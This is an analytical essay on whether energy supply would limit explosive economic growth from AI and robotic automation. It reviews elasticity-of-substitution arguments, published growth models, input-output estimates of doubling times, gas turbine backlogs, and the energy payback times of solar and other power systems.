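| 100 | 79 (5%) | 17 (84%) | 2.1 (nearly 100%) |
| No limit | No limit (5%) | 20 (approaches 100%) | 2.1 (approaches 100%) |

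During the first doubling of other inputs, output is nearly the same whether the elasticity of substitution is 1 or 0.5, so forecasters could learn little from an early boom about whether energy would eventually limit output. Energy's share of costs would be a better warning sign, because with an elasticity of 0.5 it would already have doubled by then.

Growth also slows well before output reaches the ceiling. If other inputs grew by 30% a year and σ were 0.5, output would take about 11 years to grow tenfold. By then energy would account for half of all costs, and output would be growing by about 14% a year.

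The ceiling is much more sensitive to the elasticity than to the starting share. At σ = 0.5, doubling the share from 5% to 10% halves the ceiling from 20 to 10. With the share kept at 5%, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the ceiling from 20 to about 1,100. At σ = 0.8 it is 160,000, which is too high to limit growth this century.

If an economy suddenly lost 90% of its energy and kept everything else, the same formula implies that output would fall by 11% at σ = 1, 31% at σ = 0.5 and 79% at σ = 0.2. A fall of only 11% is hard to believe in the weeks after such a loss, so an elasticity of 1 can't describe the short run.

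### How easily can other inputs replace energy?

In the short run, firms can't easily replace energy because they have to use the machines they already own. The studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite put elasticities of substitution between inputs well below 1 over a few years, and sometimes close to zero, but they cover inputs in general, not energy specifically. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine 2025) cites an imprecise estimate of 0.42 for replacing energy with labour and capital in mining. At 0.42, the ceiling in the example above would be about nine times today's output, but an estimate from one industry is weak evidence about a whole economy.

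Over decades, innovation lets an economy replace energy much more easily than the short-run response suggests. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) uses US data to estimate a short-run elasticity of substitution close to zero between energy and the combination of capital and labour. It also finds that energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly when oil prices rose in the 1970s. Firms could save little energy with their existing equipment, but they could develop equipment that needed less.

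Oil's later history fits this account. By 1999 oil sales had fallen back to about 1% of world output. New oil fields and a switch to other fuels contributed to this drop, so the fall alone doesn't measure the elasticity.

In the CES function, energy-saving technology has the same effect as a larger E. If every machine did its work with half the energy, the ceiling on output would double. Chips are still quickly becoming more energy-efficient, but smelting and hauling have much less room to improve.

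It is unclear which elasticity would apply to an economy that doubled every year. The low short-run figures might apply, because a few years might be too little time to invent better processes. But half of all machines would be less than a year old, so old equipment would matter far less than it did in the 1970s, and AI researchers might find ways to save energy sooner than people did. The long-run figures could therefore apply within a few years.

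### Does the cost share understate energy's role?

Ecological economists, who study the economy as a physical system, argue that energy contributes far more to output than its cost share implies. *The Key Role of Energy in Economic Growth* (Ayres, Brockway and Aramendia, 2019) reviews the evidence for this view. The argument starts from a puzzle in standard growth accounting, Robert Solow's 1957 finding that increases in labour and capital explained only a small part of US growth. Solow attributed the rest to technical progress.

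Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr added a third input, the useful work that the economy gets from its energy after losses in engines, furnaces and other equipment. They gave this input a weight well above energy's share of costs, and their model reproduced most of the growth of the United States and Japan in the 20th century without a separate term for technical progress.

The mainstream reply relies on the same logic as Hulten's theorem. Suppose 1% more energy raised output by 0.5%. At a 5% cost share, that extra energy would cost 0.05% of output, so firms would earn back ten times what they spent. They would keep buying energy until the return fell and energy's share of costs matched its contribution to output.

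Critics can also object that useful work increases when engines improve, so a model that counts it as an energy input may just be relabeling technical progress. Ayres and colleagues cite a finding that a quarter of UK growth came from more efficient conversion of energy into useful work, which many economists would call technical progress. A close statistical fit doesn't prove a model right either. The review describes how Anwar Shaikh fitted Solow's type of function to made-up data that spelled "HUMBUG" when plotted. Ayres and colleagues use this against the standard approach, but it is also a reason for caution about models that add energy.

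Ecological economists respond to the point about profits by noting that a firm can't raise a lathe's output by supplying more electricity than it was designed to use, so firms may not be able to earn a tenfold return by buying more energy. This is a good answer, but it amounts to claiming that σ is low in the short run, which mainstream economists can accept.

Much of the disagreement disappears if other inputs can't easily replace energy. Energy can be both cheap and essential, because its price depends on the value of the last unit rather than the value of the whole supply. David Stern and Astrid Kander took this view in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2012), using Swedish data and a CES production function with a low elasticity of substitution (σ below 1). In their model, scarce energy holds growth back strongly, as it did before industrialisation.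 Once energy becomes abundant, the economy behaves much like Solow's growth model, which leaves energy out. If machinery in an AI-driven economy grew faster than the energy supply, scarce energy could start to hold growth back again.

### How growth models of AI treat energy

Most models of AI and economic growth leave energy out or include it in a form that can't cap output. This choice is often reasonable for their purpose, but it means their forecasts of explosive growth aren't evidence that energy supply could keep up.

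Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider energy as one of several inputs that might be hard to expand. They calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could grow about a hundredfold. Output could then rise at least a hundredfold even without gains in efficiency. At 30% growth a year, that would take 18 years. They think such limits are unlikely to block explosive growth. They understate sunlight by a factor of about four and overstate energy use by a factor of about two, so the real margin is closer to 9,000-fold. However, the size of the margin doesn't show how quickly anyone could build the equipment to use it.

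They also give a condition for growth to keep accelerating: a 1% increase in all the inputs that investment can expand has to raise output by at least 0.68%. With a fixed energy supply and energy at 5% of costs, it would raise output by 0.95%, which meets the condition. But that figure falls as energy's share rises. In the example with σ = 0.5, it drops below 0.68% once output is 6.4 times today's.

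Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, acknowledge that a fixed input that complements the others must eventually stop growth, with its share of income rising to 100%. They think this limit is unlikely to constrain growth soon, partly because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that share is not clearly rising. They therefore use the Cobb–Douglas form, in which a fixed resource slows growth but never caps output. With a 5% resource share and full automation, output in their model grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, so 1% yearly progress would support 20% yearly growth.

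The small share of costs that goes to resources is weaker evidence than it looks that they won't hold back growth, because even an input that is hard to substitute has a small share while it is plentiful. In the CES example, energy's share starts at 5% whether output can eventually reach only 2.1 times today's level or can grow without limit.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a detailed simulation of investment, automation and growth. Its production function combines labour tasks, capital and a fixed factor that can stand for natural resources, again in Cobb–Douglas form. Energy appears only in a limit on total computing, not as a separate input. The limit is based on 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and the highest efficiency that chips of the present kind could theoretically reach. At the efficiency of an H100, that much computing would take about 25 times all the sunlight the Earth receives.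 The limit is therefore far too high to represent a power shortage in the next decade, and *GATE* leaves electricity supply to future work.

Leaving out a limit on power affects the model's results. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the model's growth rate can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that bottlenecks between tasks slowed growth less than they expected. The model's recommended investment in AI for 2025 alone is $25 trillion. If all of that bought servers and data centres at today's prices, they would draw about 0.7 TW, equal to a fifth of the world's electricity consumption. Potlogea and Ho consider the default growth forecasts far too aggressive. They tested the effects of uncertainty among investors, underinvestment in research and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs, but not of a limit on power.

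*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. This makes the tasks "weak links", or potential bottlenecks, so total output would stay finite even if the output of every task but one were infinite. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even if machines had kept improving at their historical rate on tasks already automated.

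In their preliminary simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation with AI follows past patterns. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines do the last tasks left to people. The model includes capital and labour but not energy. A fixed energy supply would be another weak link that automating the remaining human tasks wouldn't remove.

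At the other extreme, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power grows without bound and shows that output grows at the same rate as computing power once AGI can do all the work that growth depends on. Restrepo includes energy production in that work, and suggests reading "compute" as computing and energy combined where the work is physical.

If output did follow computing power, a fixed power supply would still allow growth of 40% a year for as long as chips kept improving at their present rate. That growth could not last indefinitely. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. At the maximum chip efficiency assumed in *GATE*, this would take about 650 billion times the Sun's power output.

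A reply, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), considers what happens if computing power instead approaches a finite maximum. Human labour can then remain worth using, because machines that could replace it would use scarce computing capacity. A lasting energy limit would be one way to reach that outcome.

### Can automated industry build its own energy supply?

The fixed energy supply in the CES example is an extreme assumption, because a shortage would make new supply very profitable. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in other inputs would raise the price of energy about 48-fold relative to other goods. Electricity that costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour today would cost $4.80. A watt of solar capacity costs roughly a dollar to install and generates about 1.5 kilowatt-hours a year. At today's installation cost, new solar capacity would pay for itself in about seven weeks.

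Moving existing resources into energy production would help a great deal. Suppose energy production uses 5% of the economy's labour and capital, and automation makes everything else nearly free. Shifting the other 95% into energy could raise energy supply 20-fold if production grew in proportion to the resources used. At σ = 0.5, this would raise the ceiling on output from 20 to 400 times today's level.

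For growth to continue, machines must build more energy supply to power more machines. Lemoine notes that research on robots and growth generally ignores the energy robots need, and builds a model that includes it. In the model, robots use energy to make solar panels and more robots. If the panels are productive enough, the numbers of robots and panels can grow together indefinitely without technical progress. The panels need not be as productive if robots are cheap to build and both robots and panels last a long time.

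Solar panels suit this process because factories make them, whereas drillers must find oil deposits before tapping them. In Lemoine's model, the rate at which people discover new deposits eventually limits how fast drilling can expand. Panels need land and minerals, but the model assumes that good sites are plentiful.

Output grows much more slowly than energy in this model, because people still produce the final goods. If labour earns 60% of income and energy 5%, energy growth of 30% a year raises output per person by only about 2% a year. If robots also did that work, output could grow as fast as energy.

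When industry can expand the energy supply, a low elasticity delays growth instead of imposing a fixed ceiling on output. If σ is again 0.5, and other inputs double every year while energy doubles only every two years, output would reach about a thousand times its present level after 12 years, compared with ten if energy kept pace. The delay would keep lengthening, because output would eventually double only as often as energy did. If the energy supply did not grow, output would never exceed 20 times its present level.

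Energy would cap growth only if expanding the supply required something machines couldn't produce. That could be a permit only people can grant, a site nobody will give up, or more capacity for the Earth to shed heat.

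## How fast could energy use rise once machines build machines?

If robots and AI could do every job needed to make more robots, factories and power stations, the world's electricity supply could double from today's 3.3 TW in about four years and double again, to 13 TW, in about two more. It would reach perhaps a petawatt in 14 to 25 years. These periods begin only once machines can do all of those jobs, and the economy would have to save a far larger share of its output than the United States does now.

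### Three stages

In Forethought's analysis of the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the explosion to start after AI has automated cognitive work and to pass through three stages. In the first, people still do the manual work, but AI systems watch through cameras and tell them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold.

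This estimate is probably too high. Better workers would hardly reduce the electricity needed to smelt a tonne of aluminium, so making ten times as much would still take nearly ten times the power. A reader of Forethought's post also pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce couldn't double even if every office worker joined it.

In the second stage, robots replace manual workers and build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from tiny parts. Small things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time that might be possible for machines. Nobody has built such machines, so the second-stage estimates are the useful ones for energy planning.

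Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of the first self-copying robots in two ways. One starts from US manufacturing, which adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the analysis prints "bn" for both). At that rate, it takes about two years to add as much value as the buildings and equipment are worth. If each new factory immediately helped to build the next, compounding would cut the doubling time to 1.4 years. Better management by AI could shorten it further, and they settle on a year or less.

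The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes rented factory space, and a robot population doubling every few months would need new factories built in weeks. Allowing for factory construction lengthens the estimated doubling time to one or two years, though cheaper AI planning and design might halve it. Forethought's main text gives an initial doubling time of around a year and its appendix gives "a few years", so the estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

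Robots would also get cheaper as factories gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Nine doublings would then take a little over five years instead of nine, and if energy use kept pace, it would rise from 19 TW to about 10 PW. Energy use might not keep pace, though. In the studies Davidson and Hadshar collected, energy industries needed between two and ten doublings of production to halve their costs, and they acknowledge that one slow-improving type of equipment could hold back the rest.

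### What the input-output tables record

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, bases a more detailed estimate on input-output tables. The US government compiles these by asking firms what they buy and from which industries. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes ore, electricity and machining. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder notes that Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

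The latest detailed tables cover 2017. The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses them in four steps.

1. For each of 398 sectors, find the inputs that a dollar of output uses up.
2. Find the stock of buildings and equipment that the sector needs for each dollar of yearly output, and how much of it wears out each year.
3. Remove the workers and add what replaces them. Every job needs computing, and manual jobs also need robot bodies. A $30,000 robot replacing four workers paid $70,000 each comes to about 10 cents of equipment per dollar of yearly wages. Computing adds about 5 cents.
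4. Set consumption to zero, reinvest everything, and find the mix of sectors that can grow fastest.

In that mix every sector grows at the same rate, g, and each product has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every sector, A the inputs used up per dollar of output, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment each sector needs. The highest possible g is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it.

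### An example with two sectors

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. Each factory machine builds one new machine a year, using 0.2 units of energy. A power station needs three machines to supply one unit of energy a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Factories that make 100 machines a year need 20 units of energy. The economy therefore has 100 machines in its factories and 60 in its power stations. Of the 100 new machines made each year, 16 replace worn-out ones and 84 add to the stock of 160. The stock grows at a rate of 84 ÷ 160, or 0.525 a year, and doubles in 1.3 years.

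The power supply also affects growth in this example. If power stations needed six machines per unit of energy instead of three, the total stock would be 220 machines. Only 78 machines a year would be left for expansion, and the doubling time would rise to two years. If power stations still needed three machines per unit but people took half of the 84 spare machines for their own use, doubling would take 2.6 years.

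### How fast the whole economy could double

Binder's full calculation gives similar rates. The table below adds one complication at a time. The doubling times follow from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| | Today's working hours | Day and night, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
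| Mining needs twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment takes time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people save. Binder expects competition to push saving higher, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. A similar calculation for other rich countries gives results comparable to those for the United States.

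The cost of robots and computing slows growth only a little because it is low compared with wages. According to Binder's article, even a tenfold increase in this cost would make no significant difference, but in the more detailed calculation it raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, with plants running day and night and before allowing for mining, delays or consumption. Carlsmith's range for the computing power of a brain allows for a hundredfold increase in computing, so the cost of computing could slow growth considerably if the first human-level AI were inefficient.

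Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth. Binder estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. If delays and consumption are ignored, an economy running on fossil fuels would double every 0.9 years. The doubling time would be 1.4 years with nuclear power at the costs expected in 2030, and 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply, as Binder accepts, so the solar economy would need more equipment and take longer than 1.5 years to double.

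The third row of the table only partly accounts for this, because it doubles the equipment needed for mining and drilling but doesn't replace the power supply. Applying similar installation delays to the solar economy would give a doubling time of about 1.7 years before any consumption, which is a better starting point for an economy that stopped burning fuel.

Changing how factories work could speed up growth. The 2017 methods use a lot of machinery to save expensive human labour. If labour were almost free, firms could go back to older methods that used more workers and less equipment, stop building offices, and make cheaper machines that wear out sooner. With these kinds of changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the calculation with present methods because it depends on guesses about how flimsy equipment can be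 and on comparing industries across 70 years. A factory that saved on machinery might also use more energy per tonne of output.

### Why electricity is slow to double

Today's economy would have to shift towards heavy industry before it could grow at these rates. Binder modelled the shift across 71 sectors, while keeping people's consumption at its present level or letting it rise. A planner in the model decides each year which sectors to expand. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because rapid growth needs far more of both than the country makes now. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest of the key sectors.

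Utilities are slow to expand for two reasons. Power stations and grids need a lot of equipment per dollar of output. Utilities are also already large, so doubling them takes far more construction than doubling a small industry, and the rest of the economy has fewer resources to divert to the task.

The same thing happens in the two-sector example if the machines start in the wrong places. Suppose 40 of the 160 machines are in the works and 120 are in power stations, and households use 32 of the 40 units of energy. The works make only 40 machines a year, and 16 of those replace worn-out ones. Doubling the power supply takes another 120 machines in power stations, plus many more in the works to use the extra energy. If households' use stays the same and all spare machines go into expansion, energy output doubles after 4.0 years and again after another 1.9. The second doubling is faster because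 by then most of the economy is making machines.

These times are close to Binder's only by chance, because the example's numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic. Binder reports that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The timing depends partly on how soon new equipment starts work and how much output is saved. If plants ran day and night and new equipment started work at once, the first doubling would take 2.4 years. With a half-year delay and half of output saved, the first would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% saved, the first would take 6.7 years. For comparison, private investment in the United States is now about 18% of output.

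### The path in terawatts

If the whole world followed Binder's path, electricity consumption would reach 6.6 TW after four years and 13 TW after six. The later doublings would depend on how much people consumed and how the economy got its power.

| Doubling time after year six | Reaches 100 TW | Reaches 1 PW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 years | Year 9 or 10 | Year 13 or 14 |
| 2 years | Year 12 | Year 18 or 19 |
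| 3 years | Year 15 | Year 25 |

Applying an American model to every country overstates how fast energy use could rise, because many countries have much less industry to start from. If the United States alone automated, its electricity supply would grow from about 0.5 TW to 2 TW in six years, and the world total would rise from 3.3 to 4.8 TW even if no other country used more.

Even the first doubling would require a very large amount of construction. It would add 3.3 TW in four years, an average of about 0.8 TW a year, which is about 12 times the growth in the world's solar generation in 2025.

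### Turbines, transformers and chips

Power equipment is already scarce. GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, had a backlog of 116 GW of gas turbines in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Articles published in August put Siemens Energy's backlog at close to 70 GW, with waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*), and the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi's backlog of large-frame turbines at 35 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*).

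Together these backlogs come to about 220 GW. If every turbine were delivered and ran continuously, the turbines would supply 7% of the 3.3 TW needed for the first doubling. At present waiting times, a turbine ordered from Siemens Energy on the day machines took over all work would arrive after most of the four years had passed.

Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity, and the Italian supplier Ansaldo is re-entering the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). High demand could last through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), which gives companies a reason to build more factories. Connecting new power stations and factories to the grid also takes transformers, and Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer production by 50% by 2030. If other manufacturers did the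 same, the increase would be half of what a doubling in four years requires.

Binder leaves such backlogs out of the long-run growth rate, because a long queue doesn't mean that a turbine takes years to make. This is fair for later doublings, when there would be many more turbine factories, but less convincing for the first. The transition model limits each sector to the equipment it has, but it treats all machinery as one sector, so a shortage of turbines wouldn't show up if the country had plenty of other machines. A factory that makes tractors can't quickly switch to making turbine blades that withstand burning gas. Solar panels and batteries could fill much of the gap, and automated firms could pay far more than today's customers to expand the supply of turbines. But the four-year figure probably leaves too little time for specialised equipment.

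Chips raise a similar problem. Some readers of Binder's series expect advanced chip factories to be the main bottleneck because they are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replies that chips would be a small part of the equipment in an automated economy, so it could build more factories well in advance. But Binder hasn't studied chip production in detail and accepts that treating chips as part of a larger sector could hide the problem. The computing power of the world's AI chips has been doubling every seven months, much faster than anything in Binder's model, but a shortage of fast memory already limits how many chips companies can make. Some of that growth also came from better designs and from factory space previously used for other products, and both sources are limited.

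### Long construction times

A power station that takes years to build ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing something. In a fast-growing economy this is expensive. Binder uses a simple formula to show the effect:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here L is the delay in years between using the materials and getting the first output, a is the growth rate without the delay, and g is the rate with it. When it runs day and night without delays, Binder's economy grows at 0.79 a year and doubles every 0.9 years. A delay of half a year on all equipment raises the doubling time to 1.2 years, a delay of two years to 1.9, and a delay of four years to 2.6.

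Long delays therefore slow growth considerably, but they don't stop it. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use materials throughout construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could put up most structures in three to six months. That may be optimistic for nuclear plants and long power lines, where permits and safety checks take up much of the time. Companies trying to expand fast would favour power sources they could install quickly, even if they cost more.

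### Whether growth would come near the maximum

Binder's model shows that an automated economy could grow this fast with known production methods. It does not estimate the probability that AI and robots will be able to do all the work, or that people will let them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that full automation may not happen, but calls this a question about technology rather than economics. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), concluded that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, and the title of Binder's article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is more confident than the calculation justifies.

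Weak demand could stop growth long before limits on the equipment did. Binder argues that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach about 190 TW. Ordinary consumer demand could therefore support three or four doublings if people could afford what the machines made. Reaching a petawatt would require another source of demand, such as much more computing or countries expanding their industry out of fear of one another. Binder expects such competition between countries, and the model assumes that the investment takes place.

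Some tasks might remain with people because machines can't do them or because customers prefer a human. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If electricity use grew by the same factor, it would reach about 66 TW. The calculation assumes that anyone can do the remaining task. If the task were approving the design of nuclear plants, few of the freed workers could help, and it could limit growth much sooner. Binder expects AI to take over the last tasks by the time they would limit growth.

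Governments could also slow this growth. Binder doubts they could do so for long, because a country that banned the robots would see its neighbours grow rich and well armed, and one permissive country would be enough to start the process. This argument is stronger for the long run than for the first doubling. Only a few companies make large gas turbines or the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could delay everyone by restricting exports of them. A country shut out this way would have to develop its own suppliers before its first doubling, and developing them could take longer than the four years in the model.

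## How quickly can a power system produce the energy needed to copy itself?

Today's solar power systems take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make and install them. An economy that ran on them could double about every eight months at best, even if robots, factories and land cost nothing. Binder has sketched a much lighter solar system that could generate the energy used to make and install it in about ten days, and double in about two weeks. That design depends on parts nobody has made at scale, and other industries would probably make the economy grow more slowly.

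### Payback time as a speed limit

Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to deliver as much energy as people spent building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and yields 10 MJ a day, so it repays its energy in ten days. A thousand such panels yield 10,000 MJ a day, enough to make another hundred. The stock of panels therefore can't grow faster than 10% a day:

maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

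The shortest doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or 6.9 days here. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels supply energy for making the next ones.

An economy reaches this limit only if it uses all its energy to build more energy supply. At slower growth, the share needed is the continuously compounded growth rate multiplied by the payback time. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the growth of the solar market at about 27% a year. A fleet of panels growing at that rate, with a payback time of one year, would need 24% of its own output to make the new panels. The fleet could not double every six months, because that would take 139% of its output.

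### What life-cycle studies find

Life-cycle studies add up the energy used at every stage, from mining to installation. Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*, give an energy payback time of 1.0 year for a European rooftop system with standard silicon panels and 0.8 years for one with thin cadmium telluride panels. Frischknecht (2022), in *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*, reported 1.2 and 0.9 years. Thinner silicon wafers and more efficient panels account for part of the improvement.

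The data from Stucki and colleagues imply that making the silicon, cells and panel takes about 56 kWh of electricity per square metre, including 40 kWh for the silicon, which takes a lot of energy to purify. The panel generates the full 56 kWh in about 100 days. Glass, metal, inverters, mountings and fuel for heat account for most of the rest of the one-year energy payback time.

The studies calculate these payback times in primary energy, counting each kilowatt-hour from the panel as the fuel energy a power station would have used to generate it, about three kilowatt-hours. The payback time therefore depends on the efficiency of local power stations as well as on sunshine. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports 0.44 years for a Chinese-made panel in India and 1.42 years for the same panel in Canada. India is sunnier, but not three times as sunny,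 so much of the difference probably comes from how efficiently each country generates its other electricity.

The payback time is longer if only the electricity delivered is counted. Stucki and colleagues' silicon system uses 0.44 MJ of fossil energy for each kilowatt-hour it generates over 30 years, or 13.2 MJ per kilowatt-hour of yearly output. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ, so the system needs 3.7 years to deliver as much electrical energy as the fossil energy used to make it.

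For an economy that runs entirely on solar power, the right figure is between 1.0 and 3.7 years. Much of the fuel was burned to generate electricity for factories, and a solar economy would have to supply only that electricity. But factories that burned fuel for heat might need almost as many joules of electricity instead. At a sunnier site, averaging 200 watts of sunlight per square metre instead of Europe's 152, the range would be about 0.8 to 2.8 years.

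Newer panels may have a shorter energy payback time. Stucki (2026), in *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*, uses data from 83 factories and finds emissions of 19.7 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, down from 35.8 in the earlier study. Part of the drop may come from a larger system and a different database, and emissions are only a rough guide to energy use. In July 2026, Philipps and Warmuth still gave a payback time of about one year.

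Binder concludes from published studies that today's other energy sources also take around a year to produce the energy needed to copy themselves. Wind turbines generally take six months to a year, measured in primary energy. Estimates for nuclear plants range from a few months to several years, mainly because some studies count only construction while others add decades of mining and enriching uranium. A gas plant produces less energy than its fuel contains, so the calculation has to exclude the fuel. The plant contains roughly 30 tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of concrete per megawatt, which take about 500 gigajoules to make, or six days of its output. Turbines, wells and pipelines add to that. Fuel-burning plants can therefore multiply faster than solar panels while the fuel lasts.

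### Energy compared with other industries

Binder uses the same input-output tables as the economy-wide growth model to calculate a payback time for each industry. The steel industry's payback time is how long it takes to make all the steel used, directly or through suppliers, to build another steel industry of the same size. Binder again assumes that machines do all the work, nearly around the clock, and that firms build nothing that only human workers need.

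| | Today's methods | All-electric economy on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Shortest doubling time, whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

The two figures for power generation measure different things. The 30-day figure covers only the electricity needed to build power stations, because coal for steel and diesel for trucks are counted under other industries. In the all-electric economy, electricity also replaces that coal and diesel, and solar panels take more energy to build than gas plants of the same output.

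With today's methods, power generation alone could double every three weeks, but the whole economy would take seven months to double because each industry also depends on machines, buildings and materials from the others. Making all energy free in the model raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time to five and a half months. The production of machine tools, other equipment and steel then limits growth.

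Energy matters much more in the solar economy. Power generation alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, close to the 0.48 that the whole economy achieves. If energy were free, its source would make little difference, so the solar economy could presumably also reach about 1.5 a year, three times its present maximum. By a rough interpolation, halving the payback time of solar power to 0.8 years would shorten the economy's doubling time from 17 months to about 11. Cutting the payback time to ten days would shorten the doubling time to about six months.

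### The least energy it takes to make a material

A power system's payback time depends on how much material it contains and how much energy each kilogram takes to make. The energy per kilogram has a thermodynamic minimum, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, which is the least work that could turn the raw materials into the product, however good the equipment.

Iron and aluminium occur in nature bound to oxygen, and removing the oxygen takes at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron and 29 MJ per kilogram of aluminium. Aluminium smelters use 54 MJ of electricity per kilogram, a little under twice the minimum. The best iron plants also use no more than about twice their minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed either ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more complex equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, which itself takes energy to build.

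The theoretical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero, because most copper ore contains sulfur, and burning off the sulfur releases more energy than freeing the copper requires. In practice, producing copper takes about 37 MJ per kilogram, largely because miners have to dig up and crush around 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Better processes could therefore reduce the energy needed to make common metals by perhaps half. Using less material could save far more, because most materials take broadly similar amounts of energy per kilogram, but layers in a solar panel can range from a few millimetres thick to less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

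### A solar system designed to last a year

Today's solar panels last for decades because they have thick glass and a sturdy frame. In an economy whose power supply doubled every few months, at any time most panels would be new, so durability would be worth much less. Binder designed a system that has to last only one year.

The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with roughly 11 kilograms for a glass panel. It contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one the infrared that passes through.

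Making a square metre of perovskite solar film takes 4.1 MJ. Plastic accounts for almost half of this, the coatings that keep out moisture for 29%, and the perovskite itself for only 7%. At a sunny site, the film would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, assuming 25% efficiency and a further 20% loss from dust, heat and wiring. At that rate, it would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

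The film also needs copper cables to carry the current to a converter at the centre of each hectare, which raises the voltage. Including them brings the total to about 6 MJ per square metre and the payback time to 1.7 days. Stucki and colleagues' rooftop system takes about 2,700 MJ of fossil energy per square metre of panel, about 450 times as much.

The design uses iron-air batteries for power at night. Charging them turns iron ore into metallic iron, and letting the iron rust in air releases electricity. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, so the system needs more panels. Lithium-ion batteries return 85% to 90%, but they contain about ten times as much material for each unit of energy stored. The iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain. Storage raises the payback time to 4.3 days if people use the power where it is generated.

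Carrying the power elsewhere takes aluminium wires on steel towers. Higher voltages allow thinner wires but require taller towers, and the total energy needed to make both is lowest at around 500,000 volts above and below ground potential.

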